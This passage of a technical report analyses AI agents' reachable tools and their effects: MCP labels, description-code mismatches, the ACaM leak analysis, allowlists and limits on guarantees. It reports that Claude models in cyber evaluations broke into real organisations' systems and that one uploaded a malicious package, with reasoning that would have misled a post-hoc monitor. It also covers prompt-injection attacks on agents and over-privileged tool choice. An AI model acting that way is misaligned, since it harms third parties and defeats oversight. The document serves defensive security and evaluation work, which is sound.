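A perfect list of an agent's reachable tools can still give a poor idea of what the agent can do. If the support program's developers attached `run_sql` to Triage, the list would grow by only one name, but the model could then read or change anything the program's database account allows, including records that no other tool can change.

An *effect* is what a call does outside the model, such as writing a file or sending a message. Write $F(t)$ for the effects that tool $t$ can have on its own, and $F(R)$ for the effects that the model can cause with all the reachable tools, in any order the program permits. Then

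$$\bigcup_{t \in R} F(t) \;\subseteq\; F(R).$$

To work out the left-hand side, an analyst has to know what each handler does, which its name and description may not reveal. The right-hand side can be larger because tools can pass data to one another.

### One shell, many effects

Takashita inventoried the tools in one session of a commercial coding agent. Of the harness's 143 tools, 43 were visible at the start and the other 100 appeared only after a search, as in deferred loading. The agent listed the tools itself and used their descriptions to sort their effects into ten classes.

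The starting list left out 70% of the tools, but the 43 it included covered all ten classes of effects. One of the 43 was a shell, which runs any command the model writes.

Takashita then used this inventory to examine what a developer would gain by blocking tools by name. For each class of effect, Takashita calculated whether the effect would still be reachable if every tool with that effect except the shell were removed.

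| Effect | Tools at the start | Tools found by searching | Still reachable through the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | yes |
| Change the code repository | 1 | 7 | yes |
| Read secrets from the environment | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Change an external service | 12 | 28 | no |
| Publish something | 1 | 9 | no |
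| Reach a person | 7 | 4 | no |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | no |
| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | no |

The shell could still produce five of the ten effects. It lacked the credentials for the other five, such as an identity for sending messages. If someone had saved a messaging token where the shell could read it, the agent could probably have messaged people again without any change to its list of tools.

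Removing only the shell would have achieved even less. The agent could no longer have read secrets from the environment, but it would have kept every other class of capability because each had at least one other tool. To stop the agent from writing files, a developer would have to remove the file-writing tools and remove or restrict the shell.

The inventory covers one session, and the agent's classification is only as good as the descriptions it read. The harness could also refuse individual calls under a permission setting that the inventory didn't cover. The five-five split depends on the credentials in that session, but the broader point is safer to generalize because shells are designed to run arbitrary commands. The string search in Takashita's test with planted faults failed for a similar reason.

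### Labels for effects

MCP lets servers describe a tool's effects with optional labels called *annotations*. For example, `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite something. An analyst could use annotations to turn a list of tool names into a rough list of effects.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in MCP's official registry. It found that the labels are common but give only coarse hints about what a call does. Even a correct label doesn't show which records a call could delete or whether anyone could restore them.

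Labels can also be wrong. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Neither Side Confirms* that the MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and looked for tools that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then paired these destructive tools with 41 applications and development kits that can connect to MCP servers.

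If all 41 asked a person before running any tool that wasn't labelled read-only or non-destructive, the destructive tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairs. In those pairs, the tool's label wrongly marked it as safe and the server didn't ask for confirmation either. Including destructive tools that the study's first filter had missed raised the share to at least 10.6%.

Missing labels cause the opposite problem. MCP treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so under this policy applications would ask users many unnecessary questions. Among the non-destructive tools that the filter had flagged, the share of pairs in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

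People and models also disagree about what counts as destructive. Yao and colleagues had language models classify the tools and two people check a sample of 60. The people were sure about 56 of them and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models called an action destructive, but the people considered it reversible or harmless. An inventory of effects therefore needs written definitions, because without them two careful reviewers may produce different lists from the same code.

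### Descriptions that don't match the code

A model chooses tools by their descriptions, but the harness or server runs their code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven ways a tool's description and code can differ, using a file-search tool as an example.

| Mismatch | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
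| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Different function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared change | Search local files by name | First lets every user change the folder |
| Undeclared data transfer | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search query |
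| Undeclared heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | First indexes the whole disk |

An analyst who relied on the overclaiming description would list an effect the tool doesn't have. Undeclared functions, changes and transfers would lead the analyst to make the more dangerous error of leaving out something the agent can do.

To find mismatches, Shi and colleagues built a program that collects a tool's code, including helper functions up to three calls away. It prompts a language model to judge whether the description matches the code, then separately whether it doesn't. If the answers conflict, the program makes a third request to decide between them.

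The program found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Among the 17,030 tools with a usable description, the rate was 11.2%. The tools came from 2,214 servers written in Python, 35% of which had at least one mismatched tool. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally but sent them to an outside service.

Overclaiming was the most common mismatch, at 35.4%. Undeclared side effects (the last three rows of the table) were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, not counting tools with undeclared functions. The share of tools with hidden effects is therefore probably well below the headline figure of 10%.

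On the other hand, the program may have missed more mismatches than its published recall of 97% suggests. People checked 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it hadn't, and found eight errors in the first group and five in the second. But unflagged tools outnumbered flagged ones by about eight to one. If the same error rates held for all 17,030 tools, the program would have missed about 380 mismatches. Its recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of described tools would have a mismatch. These estimates are imprecise because they depend on only five errors among the unflagged tools.

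8.3% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatched tools, so finding one mismatched tool is a reason to read the code of the server's other tools.

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with the servers' code, ignoring functions that were documented but missing from the code. For 1,393 servers, or about 13%, the documentation matched less than 80% of the functions in the code. That share depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Another 3,544 servers had smaller gaps, so nearly half of all the servers had some mismatch.

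However, an undocumented function may not be a tool. Li and colleagues' program starts from every function that no other function calls, whether or not the server offers it as a tool, so it would count a leftover function like `run_sql`, which no agent can call. Their figure is better evidence of incomplete documentation than of agents having hidden abilities.

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, cite both studies when they state that descriptions and code diverge in 10% to 13% of cases. That range mixes two units, since the 10% is a share of tools and the 13% is a share of servers. The studies found mismatches in 35% and 13% of servers, and the difference shows how much the results depend on how a mismatch is defined.

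A tool may also have more access than its purpose requires. An MCP server on a user's own computer normally runs with all of that user's file permissions. When the user approves a call, the approval lets the call go ahead but doesn't limit which files the server can open. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, compare the set of file operations that hostile arguments could make a tool perform, $\text{Reach}(t)$, with the set that its description and setup justify, $B(t)$. The tool has excess access if

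$$\text{Reach}(t) \not\subseteq B(t).$$

In a first screening, 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) showed signs of file access although their main purpose wasn't working with files. Huang and colleagues call this a coarse signal because many ordinary servers save their own data. It can be used to choose which servers to examine, but it doesn't measure how many have excess access.

Huang and colleagues also confirmed 150 cases of excess access by running tools with and without a sandbox. They counted a case only if the sandbox blocked the excess access and still let the tool do its normal work, so the result doesn't show that sandboxes always succeed. Still, a sandbox is a useful precaution because it limits what the code can do even if the description is wrong. The hard part is choosing $B(t)$. Their program inferred it with the help of a language model, and they didn't measure how often the inference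 was right.

### Harmless tools in combination

Even if every description were accurate, an analyst who examined tools separately could miss what they do together. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the flight isn't refundable.

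Tools can also combine by passing on data. In the support program, `find_contact` only returns contact details to the model, and `send_email` only sends a message. But a run that calls `find_contact`, hands off to Refunds and then calls `send_email` can send a customer's address to a stranger. Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem with files, where one tool writes a file that another later reads, and the pair can exceed its proper bounds although neither tool does so alone. Their program doesn't search systematically for such pairs. Li, Cui and colleagues show more generally in *Les Dissonances* that tools attached to the same agent can read or alter one another's data.

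Santra and colleagues built ACaM to find such combinations in source code before anyone deploys the agent. They explain it with an agent that has two tools, shown here in simplified form:

```python
STATE = {}

def get_news(topic):
    STATE["token"] = os.getenv("NEWS_API_TOKEN")
    return fetch(NEWS_URL, topic, STATE["token"])

def sync_prefs():
    post(PREFS_URL, STATE)
    return "synced"
```

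`get_news` needs a token to use the news service and keeps a copy of the token in `STATE`. `sync_prefs` sends everything in `STATE` to the user's preferences service. Each function looks reasonable on its own, but if the agent calls them in this order, the preferences service receives the news token, which it doesn't need.

ACaM first divides the program into *components*, which are pieces of code such as tools, and *conduits*, which carry data between components or out of the program. Here the conduits are the environment variable that holds the token, the shared dictionary `STATE`, and the requests to the two services. The language model is also a component, but it has no source code.

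Each conduit gets a secrecy label of public, internal or secret, in increasing order of secrecy. The token starts as secret because of its name, `STATE` starts as internal, and the two network requests start as public. ACaM uses a language model to help assign these labels, but the model can only raise a label.

ACaM then traces the data through the code, analyzing components that write to a conduit before those that read from it. `get_news` writes the token to `STATE`, so ACaM raises the label of `STATE` to secret. When ACaM reaches `sync_prefs`, it can determine that the function reads a secret and which component put it there.

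ACaM next describes each component with 19 standard properties, such as whether it reads a secret or may leak one. Nearly all take the values yes, no or unknown. A language model can also propose properties for a particular agent, such as a "relay" in which one tool passes a secret to another through shared data. ACaM fills in the values it can determine from the code and uses the language model only for the rest, so the model can't change values taken from the code.

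The language model is useful here because some answers depend on what the code is for. Data-flow analysis can show that the token goes to both services, but not that only the news service needs it. If an answer depends on another component, ACaM records the condition instead of guessing. It then goes through the conditions repeatedly, using each new answer to settle others.

| Property | After examining each tool | After combining the results |
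|---|---|---|
| `get_news` reads a secret | yes | yes |
| `get_news` may leak a secret | no | no |
| `sync_prefs` reads a secret | only if `get_news` puts one in `STATE` | yes |
| `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | only if `get_news` puts one in `STATE` | yes |
| `get_news` takes part in a relay | only if `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | yes |

`get_news` puts a secret in `STATE`, so the third and fourth rows become yes. The fourth row then settles the fifth. ACaM stops when a full round changes nothing, and it marks any condition still open as unknown. The process always ends because there are finitely many properties and a settled value never changes.

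The finished graph contains a path from the environment variable through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences service. A list of tool names would contain only `get_news` and `sync_prefs`, and their descriptions don't mention the token.

### How well ACaM works

Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 24 agents whose properties they had worked out by hand. Only ten were unmodified agents from public repositories. The other 14 were variants of those ten in which the researchers had planted one or two hidden leaks.

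They scored the results with macro-F1. For each possible value of a property, such as yes or unknown, F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $Q$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average over the possible values, so that a rare value counts as much as a common one.

| Method | All 24 agents | 10 unmodified agents | 14 variants with planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.983 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
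| Static analysis alone | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.923 |
| Language models alone | 0.814 | not given | not given |

The score for language models overstates what a developer could expect, because it uses the best of twelve combinations of model and prompting method for each agent, and a developer with a new agent wouldn't know which to choose. Static analysis accounted for most of ACaM's performance. Adding a language model helped mainly with the planted flaws and raised the score on unmodified agents by only 0.029.

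The overall result is less convincing than a test on 24 unrelated agents would be, because the variants share most of their code with the ten originals and the researchers who designed ACaM also chose which flaws to plant. The scores also cover only the 19 standard properties, not the ones that a language model proposes for each agent, such as the relay in the news example.

A second test on the 14 variants shows more directly why combinations are difficult. For each planted leak, the methods had to identify where the secret came from, which functions it passed through and how it left the program. Language models alone usually got the source and exit right, but failed to give the full sequence of functions 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. A reviewer who asks a language model to check an agent's code may therefore get a correct warning without learning which function to repair.

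Once any tool's output has reached the agent's model, ACaM treats every tool that the model can call as a possible recipient of that data. This worst-case assumption fits the definition of $R$, which also allows any model output, but it can cause false alarms. ACaM's rule that code for cleaning up data never lowers a secrecy label can also cause them.

The assumption also leads to long reports. On 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 1,920 paths that a separate language-model check accepted as real. Of these, 1,692 were ways for untrusted outside text to reach the model and possibly act as instructions, a risk for almost any agent that reads web pages or other people's messages. The researchers confirmed by hand that the 123 most serious paths, which involved running code or exposing credentials, existed in the code. It makes sense for a reviewer to start with paths of that kind.

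ACaM analyzes only Python code. It doesn't cover programs that rewrite themselves after deployment, compiled code, remote services, or code that hides what it does through obfuscation or reflection. For the support program, it could analyze `send_email` but not the tools on `crm`.

When ACaM can't resolve something, it is supposed to report unknown rather than safe, but it makes an exception for files. If a program builds a file's path while running, ACaM can't determine which file it will read, and it labels the contents internal. Santra and colleagues chose this because labelling all such files secret would produce too many false alarms, and they acknowledge that ACaM can miss real leaks as a result. For example, if the file contained a password, ACaM could report that the tool reads no secret.

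## What a reachability guarantee supports and what it does not

Suppose the support program's developers add the allowlist described earlier, so the client refuses every tool on `crm` except `find_contact` and `update_contact`. They want to promise a customer that the program's agents cannot call `delete_contact`. That promise depends on the first four premises below, and also on the fifth if the customer cares about the records and not just the tool's name.

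1. The analysis covers every route to a handler.
2. The analysis is sound for the code it read.
3. The deployed code, configuration and credentials are the ones the analyst examined.
4. Tool lists from outside the program are fixed, or the program checks each name at call time.
5. No other reachable tool has the same effect.

In the notation used earlier, premises 1 to 4 support $t \notin R(E)$, where $t$ is `delete_contact`. The customer wants assurance of a different claim, $f \notin F(R)$, where $f$ is the loss of a contact's data.

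### Covering every route

An analyst who follows attachments and handoffs from Triage finds the usual routes to a handler. But a call can also come through middleware, through a function that runs on handoff, or through code that the model writes in a sandbox, and the analyst can't tell when the list of routes is complete. Some methods settle the question by convention. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, generate tests from specifications in which an agent has a tool only if the specification explicitly grants it. That rule is sensible for a specification, but using it as a premise about a program would assume that the program has no other routes, which is what the analyst is trying to establish.

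An analyst can be thorough more easily by working backward from the tool. The support program can run `delete_contact` only by sending a request to `crm`, so the analyst must find every place that can open a connection to that server. If there is only one, and it checks the tool name before sending the request, the number of routes leading to it doesn't matter.

A firewall rule that lets only the client process contact `crm` would be good supporting evidence, because it would block any route the analyst overlooked. Such a rule is especially useful if the agent can write code, because that code may open routes that didn't exist when the analyst looked. The generated code has to run in a separate process, or the firewall will treat it as the client.

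### Soundness for the code

Practical analyzers are rarely sound for a whole program, and one could ignore a language feature that the dispatcher relies on. But the guarantee about `delete_contact` doesn't require whole-program soundness. Once the analyst has shown that every request to `crm` passes through one function, the guarantee depends only on that function, the allowlist, and any code that can change either of them at runtime. Together these may be only a few dozen lines, few enough for a person to read carefully, and developers can write them without reflection or other features that analyzers handle poorly.

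The analyst can support this premise by showing that the analyzer resolved every call in that code, and by deleting the name check from a copy of the code to see whether the analyzer reports the change. A passing test suite is much weaker evidence. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the conditions in agent harnesses that depend on a model's output. Existing tests covered the code that handles tool actions better than any other part, yet they exercised every outcome of only 63 of its 165 conditions (38%) and never reached another 64. Tests can easily miss the case where a condition refuses an unlisted name, since most tests request tools that exist.

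### Matching the deployed system

An analyst usually reads a repository, while customers use a running system whose settings and tokens can change without any change to the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which a system differed from its description.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by an outside company, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems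 ran it.

Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The earliest incident, from January, was not discovered until August. A correct inventory of the models' tools could still have missed the problem, because the error affected what those tools could connect to.

Anthropic also blames the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. But it believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements about the environment.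 Neither wording enforces the boundary, but an instruction remains correct even if the connection is open, whereas a false statement can mislead the model.

For the support program, the developers could compare a hash of the running code with a hash of the code the analyst read, and ask the issuer of the `crm` token which permissions it carries. They could also try a forbidden connection from the deployed machine. All of this evidence goes out of date, but the developers can reduce the problem by having the program repeat the checks whenever it starts and refuse to run if anything has changed.

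### Controlling lists from outside

For developers to control which tools are callable, the client must check each name at call time against an allowlist that they wrote and stored with the program. If the client checks against the server's own current list instead, the operators of `crm` can make `delete_contact` callable just by adding it to that list. With the developers' allowlist, a new tool on the server can't be called until a developer adds it there, and that edit creates a new version of the program to analyze.

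A tester can check the allowlist by connecting the program to a test server that lists `delete_contact` and would run it, then having a stand-in model request the tool. If the allowlist works, the server receives no request to run it.

The operators could still change `update_contact` so that it deletes contacts. The promise about `delete_contact` would remain true, but it would no longer protect the customer's contacts from deletion.

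### Other ways to cause the same effect

Even without such a change, `update_contact` might let the model replace a customer's name, address and telephone number with blanks. If premises 1 to 4 hold but the fifth doesn't, the developers can correctly say that the model can't call the named tool, but they can't say that it is unable to cause the same effect another way. Similarly, an agent that loses its file-writing tool but keeps a shell may still be able to write files.

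The better way to establish the fifth premise is to start from the resource, because it is impractical to list everything a shell or a browser can do, alone and in combination with other tools. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's *effective authority* as the set of operations on resources that it can cause the deployed system to perform, including through any credential or tool server within its reach. If the database rejects attempts to delete or overwrite contacts for every credential in the program, those attempts fail whichever tool makes them.

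The tester can check this by trying the change with each credential directly on a copy of the database. If the program needs to update contacts, the developers can keep old versions of each record where the program can't delete them. They can then promise that the agents can't permanently destroy contact data, although an agent could still blank a record until someone restores it.

This approach also depends on knowing which credentials exist. Parkinson and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any credential or channel missing from the description of the deployment, so an administrator's password forgotten in a configuration file could defeat the guarantee.

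### One call proves presence

The developers need none of these premises to show that an agent *can* call a tool. One successful call requested by a model is enough to show this for the version that ran, if the conditions of the run fall within $E$. To show that $t$ is not in $R(E)$, they must rule out a successful call in every environment and for every sequence of outputs, which no number of failed calls can do.

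Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote requests intended to make agents in ten workflows use tools that the specifications forbade, and they found violations of 23 out of 248 restrictions. Each violation proves that the restriction can be broken in the version they tested. The other 225 restrictions may hold, or a better request may break them. They count a restriction as tested only when there is an explicit sign, such as a recorded refusal. The absence of a forbidden call isn't enough, because an agent that never tried the tool hasn't tested the restriction.

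Anthropic's count of incidents changed for a similar reason. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, but the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. The three original findings were still correct, but it was wrong to conclude from the review that there were no others. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe. This is better evidence of absence because the scan covered far more transcripts, but it still depends on what the scan could detect.

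When a platform lets agents add servers under arbitrary rules, a search that runs long enough will find any tool an agent can reach, but no method can, even in principle, confirm every case where a tool is unreachable.

### What a positive result leaves open

A tool's presence in $R$ doesn't show that a model would call it, which may depend on whether other tool calls have just failed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that gives a model both ordinary and more powerful tools, any of which can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. Models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, and did so more after failures. Parkinson and colleagues, who appear to cite the same benchmark, report that 6 of 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases.

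A model that ignores a powerful tool under normal conditions may therefore use it during an outage. Labelling the tools by privilege reduced how often models chose powerful tools too early, in every model that did this often enough to measure. Adding irrelevant information in a similar form did not have this effect, so the content of the labels seems to have mattered. Labels are worth adding, but they don't change $R$.

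$R$ also contains no information about arguments or timing. Barke and Murali separate several checks for a refund: the call must have the right form, the amount must not exceed the order total, the order number must come from information the agent has, and the program must already have established that the customer returned the item. `issue_refund` is in $R$ even if the program enforces all of these conditions. An analyst therefore has to check separately whether a refund can happen before the return arrives. A warning from such an analysis means that the configuration permits a bad run, not that one has occurred.

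Reachability also doesn't establish that harm will follow. In the audit of AGENTFLOW, most false alarms were valid paths to tools that turned out to be harmless. But Santra and colleagues chose ten serious findings from ACaM and wrote an attack for each, and all ten succeeded when the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt versions, but all ten worked once the researchers phrased them more subtly. They didn't test stronger models, which might have refused more often.

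At least two of the attacks ran when the agent loaded a file that the attacker had altered, before the model had made any decision. A list of tools the model can call would not cover attacks like these. Because the researchers picked the ten findings, the attacks' success doesn't show what share of ACaM's other findings an attacker could exploit.

### What approval changes

If `issue_refund` requires a supervisor's approval, it stays in $R$, since a supervisor may approve. The developers can't promise that the agent is unable to issue refunds, but they may be able to promise that it can't issue one without a person's consent. That promise holds only if every path to the handler includes the approval step and the dispatcher enforces it. A tester can replace the person's decision with a fixed "no" and check that the handler never starts. A guard that refuses every call, by contrast, removes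 the tool from $R$.

How much protection consent provides depends on how people give it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. That figure could reflect either careful or careless review. If one request in a hundred were harmful, users could approve 93% of all requests while refusing every harmful one, or they could approve 93% of the harmful ones too because they weren't reading the requests. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how many of them users approve. Approvers also need to see the arguments of each tool call, and even a careful approver will make mistakes if the tool does something its description omits.

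Some programs use a model as the guard. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents, its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Like a model-based filter, such a guard can make a harmful call much less likely, but it never removes a tool from $R$.

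### How far the uses are justified

Ranking findings is the least demanding use of a reachability guarantee. A reviewer with limited time can put reachable tools before unreachable ones and sort the reachable ones by effect, and a few errors will only change the order of work. Among the 238 projects in which Wang and colleagues reported risks, 129 had a tool at the end of the path that could send something outside the program, and 41 had one that could run commands or code. A reviewer could reasonably start with those 41. Unknown nodes should also rank near the top, since nobody knows what they contain.

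Reachability analysis also gives good reasons for cutting permissions, because removing an unneeded tool is safe even if the analysis wrongly found it reachable. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant with a classic GitHub token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would protect the user's other repositories, but it might be too narrow for the next task, such as fixing a failing build.

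$R$ can't show which tools a task needs, so removing every tool that looks unnecessary will break some legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such removals by the wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users they cause, as well as by the attacks they prevent. It also applies least privilege to call arguments, the data tools return and the authority sub-agents receive, which a list of tool names doesn't cover.

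Withdrawing a tool halfway through a run may come too late. Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. What the model has read stays in the conversation, so the rule counts a property even after the agent gives up the tool that introduced it. If a session already has a share $\phi$ of the three properties, the price of further authority is multiplied by

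$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}.$$

This gives 1.5 after one property and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third property. In the support program, an agent that had read a customer's ticket and looked up the customer's address could not then send an email. The rule would stop the leak described in the previous section, but also ordinary replies. The rule is a proposal, and its designers leave open how well it would work in practice.

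$R$ is a better denominator for test coverage than the list of tools in the code. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the number of tools used in tests divided by the number available. The recorded session of the support program used two tools, which is 50% of the four in Triage's first request but 33% of the six that are reachable with the allowlist in place. Including `run_sql` in the denominator would make full coverage impossible. The tools behind an unknown node can't be counted, so the tester should report the node next to the percentage.

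Kahani and Bagherzadeh count links between agents and tools, so their measure would also detect an untested link if a developer gave Triage its own access to `issue_refund`. Their generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted links. The other 21 could be false links or need better requests, so low coverage isn't evidence that a tool is unreachable. Even full coverage wouldn't be evidence of safety, because one trivial call counts as much as a thorough test. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), agent testing has no widely accepted standard for how much is enough.

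Evaluators can use $R$ to describe the system they tested if they compute it for the test environment. Readers of a score need to know which tools the agent could call, which it was offered, which it used, and whether a person or a script answered approval requests. They also need to know what the environment let those tools reach, and whether the evaluator checked this. Such a description supports comparisons between tests, but not claims about the product. For example, the models in Anthropic's incidents ran without some of the safeguards that its released models have.

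### A statement for the support program

With an invented version number, the developers' result could read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | No model in the support program can call `delete_contact` |
| Version | Release 3.2, with the configuration and credentials deployed on the date below |
| Date | December 4, 2026 |
| Assumptions | Models may output anything. Supervisors may log in and may approve any call. The operators of `crm` may change its tools at any time. Only the MCP client can connect to `crm`, and nobody edits the allowlist during a run |
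| Reachable tools | `search_orders`, `read_ticket`, `find_contact`, `update_contact`, `send_email`, and, for supervisors, `issue_refund` |
| Triggered tools | `export_report`, on the last day of each month |
| Unknown nodes | The handlers for `find_contact` and `update_contact`. The allowlist fixes their names, but their code is on `crm` and nobody has analyzed it |
| Evidence | A reviewer read all the code that connects to `crm`. A test server that offered `delete_contact` received no request for it. Other processes on the deployed machine could not connect to `crm` |
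| Not established | That the agents cannot erase contact data, since `update_contact` may be able to blank a record |
| Repeat the analysis | After any change to the code, configuration, allowlist, credentials or firewall |

If the developers removed the allowlist, the unknown node would have to cover every tool on `crm`, and they would have to withdraw the result in the first row.
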